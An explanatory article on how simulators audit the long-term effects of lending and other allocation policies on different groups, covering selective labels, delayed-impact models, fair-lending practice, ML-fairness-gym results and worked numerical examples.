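# Simulating the long-term effects of learned allocation policies on different groups

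## What is being checked, and why past data cannot settle it

An allocation policy is a rule for deciding who receives a limited good or service, such as a loan, a college place or a donated organ. The policy is "learned" when someone fits it to data or has a computer optimise it. For example, a bank may train a credit model on old loans and then lend to everyone who scores above a cut-off. Regulators and researchers have long compared how such policies treat different groups, most often by race or sex. Nearly all of those comparisons are static audits, which compare the policy's decisions or errors across groups in one fixed dataset. A long-term audit compares what happens to the groups over many rounds of decisions. Because nobody has data from future rounds, it usually runs on a simulator, a program containing an artificial population and rules for how that population changes after each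 round.

### A bank and two groups

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of 600 or more. One applicant at 605 gets a loan, repays it and ends the year at 615. Another at 605 defaults and falls to 575, below the cut-off. A third, at 595, gets no loan, so nothing new goes on her record and the bank refuses her again the next year. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), a post introducing Google's simulation toolkit of the same name, describes a similar lending model, in which a repayment raises the borrower's score and the average of the borrower's group, and a default lowers both. Real scores also change for many other reasons, which the model deliberately leaves out to isolate a single feedback loop.

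Now let 100 people from each of two groups apply. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay a loan | 80 | 50 |
| Approved | 70 | 45 |
| Approved, and would repay | 64 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 64/80 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |

Demographic parity requires the bank to select the groups at equal rates, and this bank does not come close. The true positive rate is the share of people who would have repaid whom the bank approves. Equal opportunity requires that rate to be the same in each group, and here it is, at 80%. So the same set of decisions fails one common fairness test and passes another. (A bank that applied neither, and looked only to its own return, would have a profit-maximising policy.)

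We can extend the example by a year, assuming that a repayment adds 10 points to a score, a default subtracts 30, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. Group A has 64 repayments and 6 defaults, so its average rises by 4.6 points. Group B has 40 repayments and 5 defaults, so its average rises by 2.5. The gap between the groups grows by 2.1 points even though the policy satisfies equal opportunity exactly. The choice of 10 and 30 matters little, because the gap widens whenever a default subtracts less than 24 times what a repayment adds. Group B falls behind mainly because fewer of its members got a loan to repay.

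### Two things a test set leaves out

The standard way to evaluate a model is to hold back part of the data as a test set and measure the model's errors on it. This method goes wrong in two ways for a policy like the bank's.

One problem is selective labels. The bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to that applicant. Its records therefore contain the approvals in the table and the 64 and 40 repayments, but not the row of people who would repay. If 60 people in group B would have repaid instead of 50, the bank's records would be the same, but the true positive rate for group B would be 67%.

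Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an equal-opportunity gap measured only on approved applicants is always zero, whatever the policy. The true positive rate is the proportion of repaying applicants who were approved. Everyone in such a dataset was approved, so the rate is 100% for each group. Demographic parity does not have this problem, since it needs only the decisions.

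Lenders have an old workaround, "reject inference", which fills in the missing results with predictions. That helps, but the errors in the predictions leak into the fairness measure. Take the difference between the groups in the share of people who would repay, which is 30 points in the table. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the difference an auditor sees after filling in the blanks equals the true one plus a distortion:

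(refusal rate of A × prediction error on A's refused) − (refusal rate of B × prediction error on B's refused)

Suppose the predictions understate repayment among refused applicants by 10 points in both groups. The errors do not cancel out when the auditor compares the groups, because the bank refused 30% of group A and 55% of group B. The auditor sees a difference of 32.5 points, and group B looks worse than it is because more of its applicants were refused.

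In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) studied 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where default is visible only for loans that the bank funded. They warn that evaluating a model on funded applicants alone can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness. Their remedy extrapolates from funded to unfunded applicants, and it assumes that the bank's past decisions depended only on information in the dataset. If a loan officer was also swayed by a good impression at interview, that assumption would be false, and the data would not reveal it. A more direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and observe whether they repay, but this costs the bank money and leaves some of those borrowers with a default.

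The second problem with a test set would remain even if the bank knew how every refused applicant would have behaved, because decisions alter later data. The loans the bank grants this year change the scores it sees next year, as Srinivasan points out, and a test set collected before the policy came into use contains none of those changes. Equal error rates across the groups today describe only today's applicants. By year five, the applicants are different people, or the same people with different records, partly because of the policy.

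Feedback loops of this sort can occur even when no one's circumstances change. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in predictive policing, sending more officers to an area leads to more reported incidents there, which then justifies sending more officers, even though crime itself may not have changed. Loops can also occur when people change their behaviour, for instance when they stop applying to a bank they expect to refuse them. Researchers call a setting performative when the policy in use changes how people behave.

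### What lenders check today

US lenders have probably been running algorithmic fairness checks longer than anyone else, because the law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about fifty years. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about what these checks involve.

Staff first check the model's inputs for any variable that is a protected characteristic or a close stand-in for one, and some institutions keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. For riskier models, such as those that approve or price loans, staff then compare outcomes between groups statistically. Lenders mostly have no record of their customers' race, so they estimate it from surname and place of residence. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of another; for the bank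 above it is 45/70, or 0.64. Another is the standardised mean difference, the difference between the groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores. Both measures use decisions or scores rather than repayment records, so selective labels do not affect the calculation.

One lawyer described a different test, in which their institution compares the default rates a model predicts for Black and white borrowers with the historic rates, and treats the model as low risk if it does not worsen the disparity. Historic default rates come only from people who got loans, so this test also has the selective labels problem.

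If a model's disparity looks too large, many lenders search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most interviewees said their firms do this by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best. Some firms accept no loss of performance.

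All of this is static auditing. In the practices that Black and colleagues report, no lender projects how its approvals will affect borrowers, or the gap between groups, over the following years. The closest practice to a forecast is that some teams estimate how much money the lender would lose by switching models. Some lenders may still project long-run effects, since the interviewers' published questions do not ask about them and the sample includes nobody from the smaller institutions. But the questions about testing were open-ended, so a routine practice would probably have come up in 38 hours of recordings.

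The legal pressure behind these programmes has also weakened since the interviews. On 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, brought into force a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact, meaning unjustified disparities that arise without intent to discriminate. Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) describes one, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* describes an earlier one, in which briefing is due to run into January 2027. Lenders still have reasons to test, because disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a separate Mondaq note.

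### Why not just try it?

A randomised trial would avoid both problems with test sets by applying the new policy to some applicants and the old one to others, then comparing the results after some time. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper on automated decisions in public and commercial institutions, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) accept that such trials usually count as the strongest evidence, but add that they are costly and can be "ethically fraught".

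Trials are most ethically troubling when a policy is suspected of causing long-term harm, which is the concern here. If a policy is suspected of lowering one group's credit over several years, a trial would confirm it by lowering the credit of real people in that group, and their records would stay damaged after the trial ended. The trial would also have to run for as long as the effect takes to appear. A small trial can also miss effects that occur at scale. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial, because a limited staff had to serve more patients and reached each of them later.

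Trials are sometimes run. In Dane County, Wisconsin, over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a defendant's computed risk score before deciding on bail, then tracked the defendants for two years. Showing the score made a negligible difference to the judges' decisions overall. The experiment was presumably tolerable because a judge decided every case, whether or not the score was shown. Randomising a bank's automated cut-off would directly change who gets a loan, with no person deciding in between.

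The other option is to introduce the policy for everyone and measure afterwards, but this reveals unequal effects only after people have experienced them. Kentucky did more or less this in June 2011, when a new law told judges to give more weight to risk scores and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason. Liu and colleagues summarise a later study by Albright, which found that Black and white defendants had fared about the same before the law. After it, white defendants got more of the new leniency, with short-term gains 30% larger than those of Black defendants in the low-risk category and 62% larger in the moderate-risk category.

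### The loop inside a simulator

Simulators are meant to provide some of that knowledge earlier. Their details vary widely, but they all run the same loop. Each person in a population has a state, such as a credit score and a group. The policy makes a decision about each person, and a result follows, such as repayment or default. A transition rule, the part of the program that determines how a person's state changes after a decision and its result, then updates the population, and the next round begins.

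The formal version is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions. In the notation that Gohar and colleagues use, it has these parts:

- a set of states *S* (income levels, say) and a distribution *ρ* of starting states
- a set of actions *A* (accept or reject)
- transition probabilities *T*, which give the chance of each next state for every combination of current state and action
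- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* (the bank's profit)
- a discount factor *γ*, normally between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If a default ten years ago should still matter, the modeller must include it in the state. The usual goal is a policy that maximises the expected value of the discounted sum *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …, where *R*ₜ is the reward in round *t*. That reward is the bank's profit, so borrowers' interests don't count unless someone adds them. Valdrighi and colleagues do this with a constraint that keeps the difference between the groups on the chosen fairness measure below a small tolerance in every round.

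Most of a simulator's conclusions depend on *T*. In the bank example, if refused applicants' scores rise by 10 points a year as old debts drop off their records, instead of staying the same, group A's average rises by 7.6 points and group B's by 8.0. The policy then narrows the gap instead of widening it, even though the bank, the applicants and the decisions are the same. The bank's own files cannot show which assumption is right, because the two versions differ only in what happens to people the bank turned away.

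### Checking the simulator itself

Modellers separate three kinds of check. Verification means checking that the code does what its programmers intended. Given the table above, for example, the program should return 4.6 and 2.5. Calibration means fitting the simulator's parameters to data, for instance by using credit records to estimate how many points a default takes off a credit score. Validation means testing the output against real results that were not used in the fitting, such as calibrating on loans up to 2019 and then comparing the simulated scores for 2023 with the actual ones.

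A simulator can pass the first two checks and still be wrong about the world, so validation matters most. It is hard because the results available for comparison arose under the old policy, while the simulator is meant to predict results under a new one. Liu and colleagues class this as a threat to external validity, the extent to which findings hold under conditions other than those of the evaluation. Calibrating the simulator on approved borrowers also builds the selective-labels problem into its numbers.

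The choice of what to compare also matters. Liu and colleagues recount a well-known case in which an algorithm for enrolling patients in extra care looked well calibrated across racial groups when evaluators used healthcare costs as the measure. But Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. A second evaluation, using more direct measures of need, found large disparities. Similarly, a lending simulator could predict credit scores very well but provide little evidence about whether borrowers are better off. Official use does not guarantee that a simulation is reliable either. The simulation behind the US lung transplant rules failed to identify a group that the rules later harmed.

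## One round of lending: when a fairness rule helps or harms a group

In the simplest simulator of this kind, one bank makes a single round of loans to two groups. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses such a model to show that a fairness rule can lower the average credit score of the group it is meant to protect, in cases where a bank seeking only profit would have raised it. The model is small enough to work through by hand.

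### The model

For each score *x*, the model needs three numbers about a group: *π*(*x*), the share of the group with that score; *τ*(*x*), the share of those people whom the bank approves; and *Δ*(*x*), the expected change in an approved person's score. The change in the group's mean score is the sum over all scores:

*Δμ* = Σ *π*(*x*) × *τ*(*x*) × *Δ*(*x*)

Refused applicants add nothing to the sum, because in the model refusal leaves scores unchanged on average. For approved applicants, *Δ*(*x*) depends on *ρ*(*x*), the chance that someone with score *x* repays. Suppose a repayment adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. Then *Δ*(*x*) = 75*ρ*(*x*) − 150(1 − *ρ*(*x*)), so a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

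Take an invented group B, whose members fall into three bands.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group B | Expected change per loan | Effect on the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | +7.5 | +2.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −37.5 | −18.75 |

If the bank lends only to the top band, the group's mean rises by 10.5 points. Lending to the top two bands raises it by 12.75, and lending to everyone lowers it by 6.

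Liu and colleagues plot this change against the share of the group that the bank approves, and call this the outcome curve. The curve rises and then falls, because each further loan goes to someone less likely to repay. Here it peaks at an approval rate of 50% and drops below zero at 84%.

They name the regions of the curve by comparison with the profit-maximising policy. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns. The bank then breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so it lends only to the top band, and the mean rises by 10.5. That gives these regions for group B:

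- From 20% to 56% approved, the group does better than under the profit-maximising policy (relative improvement).
- From 56% to 84%, its mean still rises, but by less than 10.5 (relative harm). The same is true below 20%.
- Above 84%, its mean falls (active harm).

### Why the profit-maximising bank does no active harm

Liu and colleagues prove that the profit-maximising policy cannot lower a group's mean score if every loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score. In the example, the bank expects a profit when the chance of repayment is above 80%, while the borrower's score is expected to rise when that chance is above 67%. Every borrower the bank approves can therefore expect a higher score, so the policy does not lower the group's mean.

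The argument for the assumption is that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults, but earns only the interest when a borrower repays. This argument fits ordinary bank loans better than very high-interest credit. If interest is so high that a default costs the lender only 0.8 times what a repayment earns, the lender breaks even at a 44% chance of repayment. It would then lend to all three bands, and group B's mean would fall by 6 points even without a fairness rule.

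### What the fairness rules do

In a second group, A, 90% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 10% have a 0.5 chance. The profit-maximising bank approves 90% of group A and 20% of group B. Demographic parity forces it to use the same rate for both groups, but it can still choose the most profitable rate, which depends on the sizes of the groups. The table shows the approval rate in group B and the change in its mean score.

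| Group B's share of applicants | Profit-maximising | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20%, +10.5 | 90%, −2.25 | 93%, −3.2 |
| 22% | 20%, +10.5 | 90%, −2.25 | 50%, +12.75 |
| 40% | 20%, +10.5 | 50%, +12.75 | 50%, +12.75 |

Under demographic parity, when group B is a small minority, the bank would rather make some bad loans there than turn away many profitable customers in group A. So it lends to nearly everyone, and group B's mean falls. When group B is 40% of applicants, those bad loans would cost too much, so the bank cuts group A's approval rate to 50%. Group B is then at the peak of its curve, but group A's mean rises by only 26 points instead of 47.

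Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, either fairness rule can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, and neither is better in all settings. They also compare the rules in a special case where the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted lower, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. In this case, if approving everyone in the lower group who scores above its average would raise that group's mean score, equal opportunity is the safer rule. It never lowers the group's mean where demographic parity raises it, and for some group sizes it raises the mean where demographic parity lowers it.

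Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend too little. Suppose 30% of group B have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 70% have a 0.1 chance, while group A is split evenly between 0.9 and 0.7. The profit-maximising bank approves 30% of group B and 50% of group A. These approvals reach 79% of the people in group B who would repay, but only 56% of those in group A. Equal opportunity requires these two shares to be equal, and if group B is a minority, the bank complies by cutting the group's approval rate from 30% to 21%.

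All these results assume that the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. If it systematically underestimates group B's scores, it lends the group too little, and a rule that raises approvals can raise them further before it starts to harm the group. Liu and colleagues also consider dropping the fairness rules and maximising the disadvantaged group's mean score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the three-band example, the bank would approve group B's top two bands if the profit limit allowed it. This avoids lending past the peak, but only if the bank has a good estimate of *Δ*(*x*).

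### The experiment on real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which researchers usually call the FICO data. The scores run from 300 to 850. The dataset contains the distribution of scores for white and Black people, and the proportion at each score who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers set the Black group at 18% of the population and used the same score changes of 75 and 150 points as above.

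When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score. The profit-maximising policy and equal opportunity raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, no policy caused a decline. A bank facing that ratio needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends cautiously even when it has to equalise approval rates.

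Only the starting population in this experiment comes from data. The researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points, and no one observed how a new loan changed anyone's score. The results depend heavily on these values. In the three-band example, if a default subtracted 75 points instead of 150, lending to everyone would raise the mean by 21 points, and the region of active harm would disappear. The experiment therefore makes a decline under demographic parity plausible for a realistic distribution of scores, but it doesn't show how likely that decline is.

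### When a fairer policy is also better for the bank

In the model, the profit-maximising bank usually lends at a rate below the peak of the outcome curve, so a modest increase in lending helps the disadvantaged group. This reduces the bank's profit, at least on the existing data. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether that trade-off still holds once the loans have changed the applicants.

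The researchers start with a menu of policies. Each policy minimises (1 − *λ*) × (the bank's loss) + *λ* × (unfairness), where the fairness weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1. On the existing data, reducing either the loss or the unfairness of any policy on the menu would increase the other. The researchers then apply each policy once, update everyone's score, and apply the same policy again to the resulting population. In this second round, some policies are bad choices for everybody, because a fairer policy on the menu does at least as well on both loss and unfairness, and better on one of them.

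The reason is easiest to see with an applicant at the bank's break-even point. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, this applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, and the bank's expected profit on the loan is 0. Suppose that repaying it raises the borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 85%. The expected profit on the next loan is then 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, and the bank has an 80% chance of getting to make it. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Approving this applicant therefore adds an expected profit of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in the second round, while refusing adds nothing.

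Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if approval at the break-even point leaves disadvantaged applicants cheaper for the bank than refusal does, then every fairness weight below some level is a bad choice in this sense. The other conditions depend on how unfairness is defined:

- Under a "Rawlsian" definition, after the philosopher John Rawls, unfairness is the burden on the worse-off group, such as its refusal rate. A higher fairness weight then never reduces either group's approvals, and the proof needs no further condition. (If the burden counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, a refusal must also not lower a score by more than a default does.)
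- Under an "egalitarian" definition, unfairness is the gap between the groups. The bank can narrow the gap by refusing more of the advantaged group, so the proof also requires the bank to gain more on one group than it loses on the other. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged one.

The researchers tested this on 500,000 simulated applicants from the same FICO data, 12% of them Black. A repayment raised an applicant's credit score by 75 points, a default lowered it by 150 and a refusal lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian definition, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a bad choice. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 580, compared with 655 under the profit-maximising policy, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. The threshold weight was 0.09 when a repayment added 37.5 points and 0.27 when it added 150. Under the egalitarian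 definition, the extra condition did not hold. The cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700, and the bank did best by ignoring fairness.

The comparison somewhat favors the fairer policies because it counts only the second round and omits the bank's first-round losses on applicants below its break-even point. The loss is small for applicants very close to that point. With the numbers above, an applicant with a 78% chance of repaying costs the bank 0.10 in the first round and brings in about 0.12 in the second, if a repayment again adds five percentage points. At 75%, the bank loses 0.25 in the first round and gains nothing in the second. Both papers also assume the bank can set a different cut-off for each group, which the law may not allow.

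The only measure of applicants' interests in these runs is the refusal rate, which doesn't show whether approved borrowers' scores improved. But according to Valdrighi and colleagues, if refusal leaves scores unchanged, approving applicants whose chance of repaying lies between the borrower's break-even point and the bank's raises their expected scores and lowers the refusal rate.

The paper's main warning is about banks that measure their performance by accuracy, which counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. In an extreme test, the researchers let scores fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased, the bank approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay. Many defaulted, their scores dropped, and refusing them in the next round then counted as correct. The bank's accuracy improved because its applicants had become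 less creditworthy. When the bank instead counted only the money it made or lost on approved loans, a higher fairness weight never improved its result. Better accuracy after a lender adopts a fairness rule therefore does not show that borrowers benefited.

### Does refusal do no harm?

Liu and colleagues assume that refused applicants' scores don't change on average. They acknowledge that a declined application can lower a real score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. The 2026 experiment instead assumes a 50-point penalty, which reverses the ranking of policies in the three-band example.

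| The bank lends to | Mean change if refusal costs nothing | Mean change if refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | −50 |
| Top band | +10.5 | −29.5 |
| Top two bands | +12.75 | −12.25 |
| Everyone | −6 | −6 |

Lending to everyone changes from the worst policy to the best once a refusal lowers an applicant's score by more than 37.5 points. The guarantee about the profit-maximising bank also fails, because the bank's policy now lowers the group's mean score by 29.5 points.

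*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) uses a model in which refusal pulls people towards a low chance of repayment, 20% in the main example. The single cut-off that is best for borrowers in the long run is then also about 20%, compared with 67% in the three-band example. Without a fairness rule, a far-sighted bank can split the groups permanently. Groups that start with an average chance of repayment of at least 76% end near 98%, and those that start lower end near 62%. Fairness rules bring the groups together if the interest rate is not too high and the bank misjudges both groups to the same degree. When it misjudges one group more than the other, the groups almost never converge. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that underestimating a group strengthened the case for fairness rules. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*,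 Zhang, Tu and colleagues also found, using a many-round model, that the same rule can narrow or widen a gap depending on whether approval or refusal improves people's later qualifications more.

Randomised trials offer some evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth. Ranking lending policies requires only the difference between applicants' outcomes after approval and after refusal, which a trial can estimate directly by assigning loans at random to borderline applicants. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman studied a South African lender that charged 200% a year and found that the randomly assigned loans brought borrowers significant net benefits. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such trials, the loans were also profitable for the lender, though less so than its usual ones, and borrowers reported more stress. However, their similar trial with small-business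 owners in Manila, reported in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010), did not support the usual claim that credit raises profits and household consumption.

The South African result suggests that refusing people a loan can harm them even when the loan is very expensive. However, it applies only to people near the cut-off. The sample was 787 rejected applicants and excluded anyone whom a loan officer found egregiously uncreditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit. The result therefore provides some support for lending to the middle band in the example, but hardly any for lending to everyone.

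### Does one score say everything relevant?

The theory in the 2018 paper also assumes that two people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. The FICO experiment instead used separate repayment rates for white and Black people, because the data showed a difference.

More recent data do too. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to Census data and found large gaps in credit scores by race, class and hometown by age 25, mainly because of missed payments in early adulthood. An earlier version of the paper reports that Black borrowers fall behind more often than others with the same score, so the gaps in scores understate the gaps in delinquency. Under another definition of bias, the same data show bias in the opposite direction.

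A small difference of this kind can determine whether a loan raises or lowers a borrower's expected score. If people with a certain score repay 70% of the time overall but 65% of the time in group B, a loan at that score lowers the expected score of a borrower from group B by 3.75 points, whereas a calculation using the overall rate would predict a rise of 7.5. The guarantee about the profit-maximising bank holds under larger errors. If that bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, it can overestimate a group's repayment rate by 13 percentage points before its loans start to lower expected scores.

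Scores can also hide large differences within a group. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used US score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those it rated low. Their model predicted default better for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and raised those borrowers' standing. In the three-band example, suppose that half the borrowers in the bottom band have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.1 chance. A bank that could tell them apart would approve the first half. At an approval rate of 75%, group B's mean would then rise by about 26 points, compared with only about 3 under the coarser score.

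## ML-fairness-gym: following the groups over many rounds

A one-round model cannot show what happens when a bank keeps lending to people whose scores its earlier loans have changed. In February 2020, Google released ML-fairness-gym, an open-source toolkit that runs the lending model of Liu and colleagues for as many rounds as the user wants. *Fairness Is Not Static*, a paper published with the toolkit, also uses it to study college admissions and the allocation of attention, such as sending inspectors to sites. A supporting paper adds infectious disease control. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022), a review of open-source auditing tools, calls ML-fairness-gym more unusual than some of the others because each decision an algorithm makes affects the next one it faces.

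### One loan, step by step

The toolkit uses the format of OpenAI's Gym, a standard framework for programs that learn by trial and error. The "environment" holds the artificial population and the transition rule. The "agent" is the program that plays the decision-maker, here a bank. In each round, the agent receives an "observation", which includes only part of the environment, and returns an "action".

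The lending environment gives each applicant a group and a whole-number credit score. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, run it with scores from 1 to 7. Take an applicant from group 2 with a score of 4, and suppose that people with this score repay 70% of the time. One round then goes like this:

1. The environment selects the applicant and draws a random number to settle whether she would repay. The draw comes out in her favour, but the bank does not receive this result.
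2. The bank receives her score and her group. Its cut-off for group 2 is 4, so it approves the loan.
3. She repays. The environment raises her score to 5 and adds the bank's earnings to its cash.
4. The program adds the round to its history and selects the next applicant.

If the bank had refused her, it would have earned nothing and her score would have stayed at 4. If she applies again later, her score carries over from the earlier rounds.

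Metrics are separate pieces of code that run over the history. They can use information the bank never had, including whether each refused applicant would have repaid. An auditor can therefore calculate a true positive rate for the whole population, which a real bank's records don't allow. The selective-labels problem can still affect the simulated bank if the user makes it learn from its own loans.

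### More loans and a wider gap

Srinivasan reports a simulation that compares two banks over 100 steps. One bank maximises its profit on each loan, and the other does the same subject to an equal opportunity constraint. Group 2 starts with lower scores.

The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for group 2 than the profit-maximising bank did. As a result, group 2 received significantly more loans, but its members defaulted more, and the gap in average credit between the groups was wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Yu and colleagues point out that the 2020 study gave the equal-opportunity bank the true score distributions and the true chance of repayment at every score, so bad estimates did not cause these results.

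Whether group 2 was better off depends on how welfare is measured. Suppose the fairness rule leads to 100 extra loans in group 2, and 60 of those borrowers repay. The group gains in both total loans and repaid loans, but its credit scores fall by 1,500 points in total under the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, which add 75 points for a repayment and subtract 150 for a default. Srinivasan accepts that one could argue for either bank, depending on whether credit scores or total loans are the measure.

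Neither measure is very good. A count of loans gives defaulted and repaid loans equal value, and a credit score leaves out what the borrower did with the money. The South African trial described earlier found net benefits from loans at 200% interest, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that a loan did harm. The simulator has no variable for consumption, stress or a job kept by repairing a car, so running more rounds can't show whether a loan helped or harmed the borrower overall.

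A later version of the lending environment gives a different answer even on credit scores. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, rebuilt it and ran it for 10,000 steps. These are their averages for the same two kinds of bank:

| | Profit-maximising | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in credit scores at the end | 3.08 | 2.71 |
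| True positive rate, group 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| True positive rate, group 2 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Bank's total return | 3,671 | 3,794 |

Here the gap was narrower under the fairness rule. The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured the gap differently. Srinivasan reports each group's average chance of repaying. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use the Kantorovich distance, which is the average number of points by which scores in one group would have to change to match the other group's distribution.

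These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the chance of repaying is 30% at a score of 2, 50% at 3, 88% at 6 and 90% at 8. If everyone in group 1 moves from 6 to 8 and everyone in group 2 moves from 2 to 3, the gap in scores grows from 4 points to 5, but the gap in the chance of repaying shrinks from 58 percentage points to 40.

The number of steps may also affect the results. Scores have a maximum, so once most of group 1 has reached it, group 1 cannot pull further ahead and group 2 can catch up. A run of 100 steps may end long before then. The size of the score changes also matters, as it did in the one-round model.

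In the last row of the table, the bank with the fairness rule surprisingly earned slightly more than the bank that maximised profit. This is probably because a bank that considers only the current loan misses later business from people just below its break-even point, as Valdrighi and colleagues suggested for the two-round case. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also ran a version in which repayment depends partly on a hidden trait, conscientiousness, as well as on the score. The equal-opportunity bank again had the higher return (1,972 against 1,840), and its gap was smaller (2.24 against 2.56).

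### Equal every year but unequal overall

The lending study also found that a bank that equalises true positive rates in every period may still have unequal rates over the whole run. The following figures are invented, and "creditworthy" means that the applicant would repay.

| | Year one | Year two | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: creditworthy applicants | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Group A: approved among them | 50 | 240 | 290 |
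| Group A: true positive rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.725 |
| Group B: creditworthy applicants | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B: approved among them | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Group B: true positive rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.575 |

An auditor who checks each year separately finds no difference between the groups. Over both years, however, the bank approved 60 fewer creditworthy people in group B than in group A, out of 400 in each group. Most of group B applied in the year when the bank was strict, and most of group A applied when it was lenient. Srinivasan calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

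In a dynamic setting, the bank's own decisions can affect the timing. If its early decisions lower scores in group B, fewer of the group's members will be creditworthy later, so more of the group's weight will fall in the early years. The yearly check would not detect this.

Several later papers therefore add up the counts before dividing. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) defines the bias of a lending policy as the absolute difference between the two groups in this quantity:

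(creditworthy applicants approved, summed over all rounds) ÷ (creditworthy applicants, summed over all rounds)

In the example, the bias is 0.725 − 0.575 = 0.15. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also use totals over the whole run. In their simulation, the difference was 0.60 for the profit-maximising bank and 0.10 for the equal-opportunity bank, so a rule about current applicants removed most of the long-run difference.

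Equality over the whole run can require unequal treatment within a year. Suppose the bank in the example notices the problem after year one. Even if it approves all 100 creditworthy people in group B in year two, the group's overall rate reaches only 250/400, or 0.625. To match that, the bank has to cut group A's rate in year two to 200/300, or 0.67. Creditworthy people in group A would then be more likely to be refused because of decisions the bank made about other people a year earlier.

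The overall rate can also hide a bad year. A bank that approves 60% of creditworthy applicants in group B in year one and 100% in year two has an overall rate of 80% if equal numbers apply each year. A bank that approves 80% in both years has the same overall rate. But the people the first bank refused in year one may not be the people it approved in year two. An auditor needs the yearly rates, the overall rate, and the number of people behind each.

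### Sending inspectors to sites

In the attention environment, a decision-maker divides inspectors among several sites but has too few to find every incident. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024), which uses a modified version, gives rat infestations as an example. The state is the average number of incidents per round at each site, and the decision is how many inspectors to send to each. The actual number of incidents varies randomly around the average. Each inspector can find at most one, so two inspectors at a site with five incidents would miss three.

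Visits also change a site's incident rate. In Yu and colleagues' formulation, the rate rises by *d* before the next round if the site has no inspectors and falls by *d* × *a* if it has *a* inspectors. Attention therefore prevents incidents in this model, whereas in the policing loop described earlier it mainly produces more reports of them. Studying over-policing would require a different transition rule.

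The fairness measure is the largest difference between any two sites in the share of incidents found. According to Yu and colleagues, a "greedy" policy found the most incidents in the 2020 study and was also considered the fairest. This policy estimates the incident rates and sends each inspector wherever an incident is most likely.

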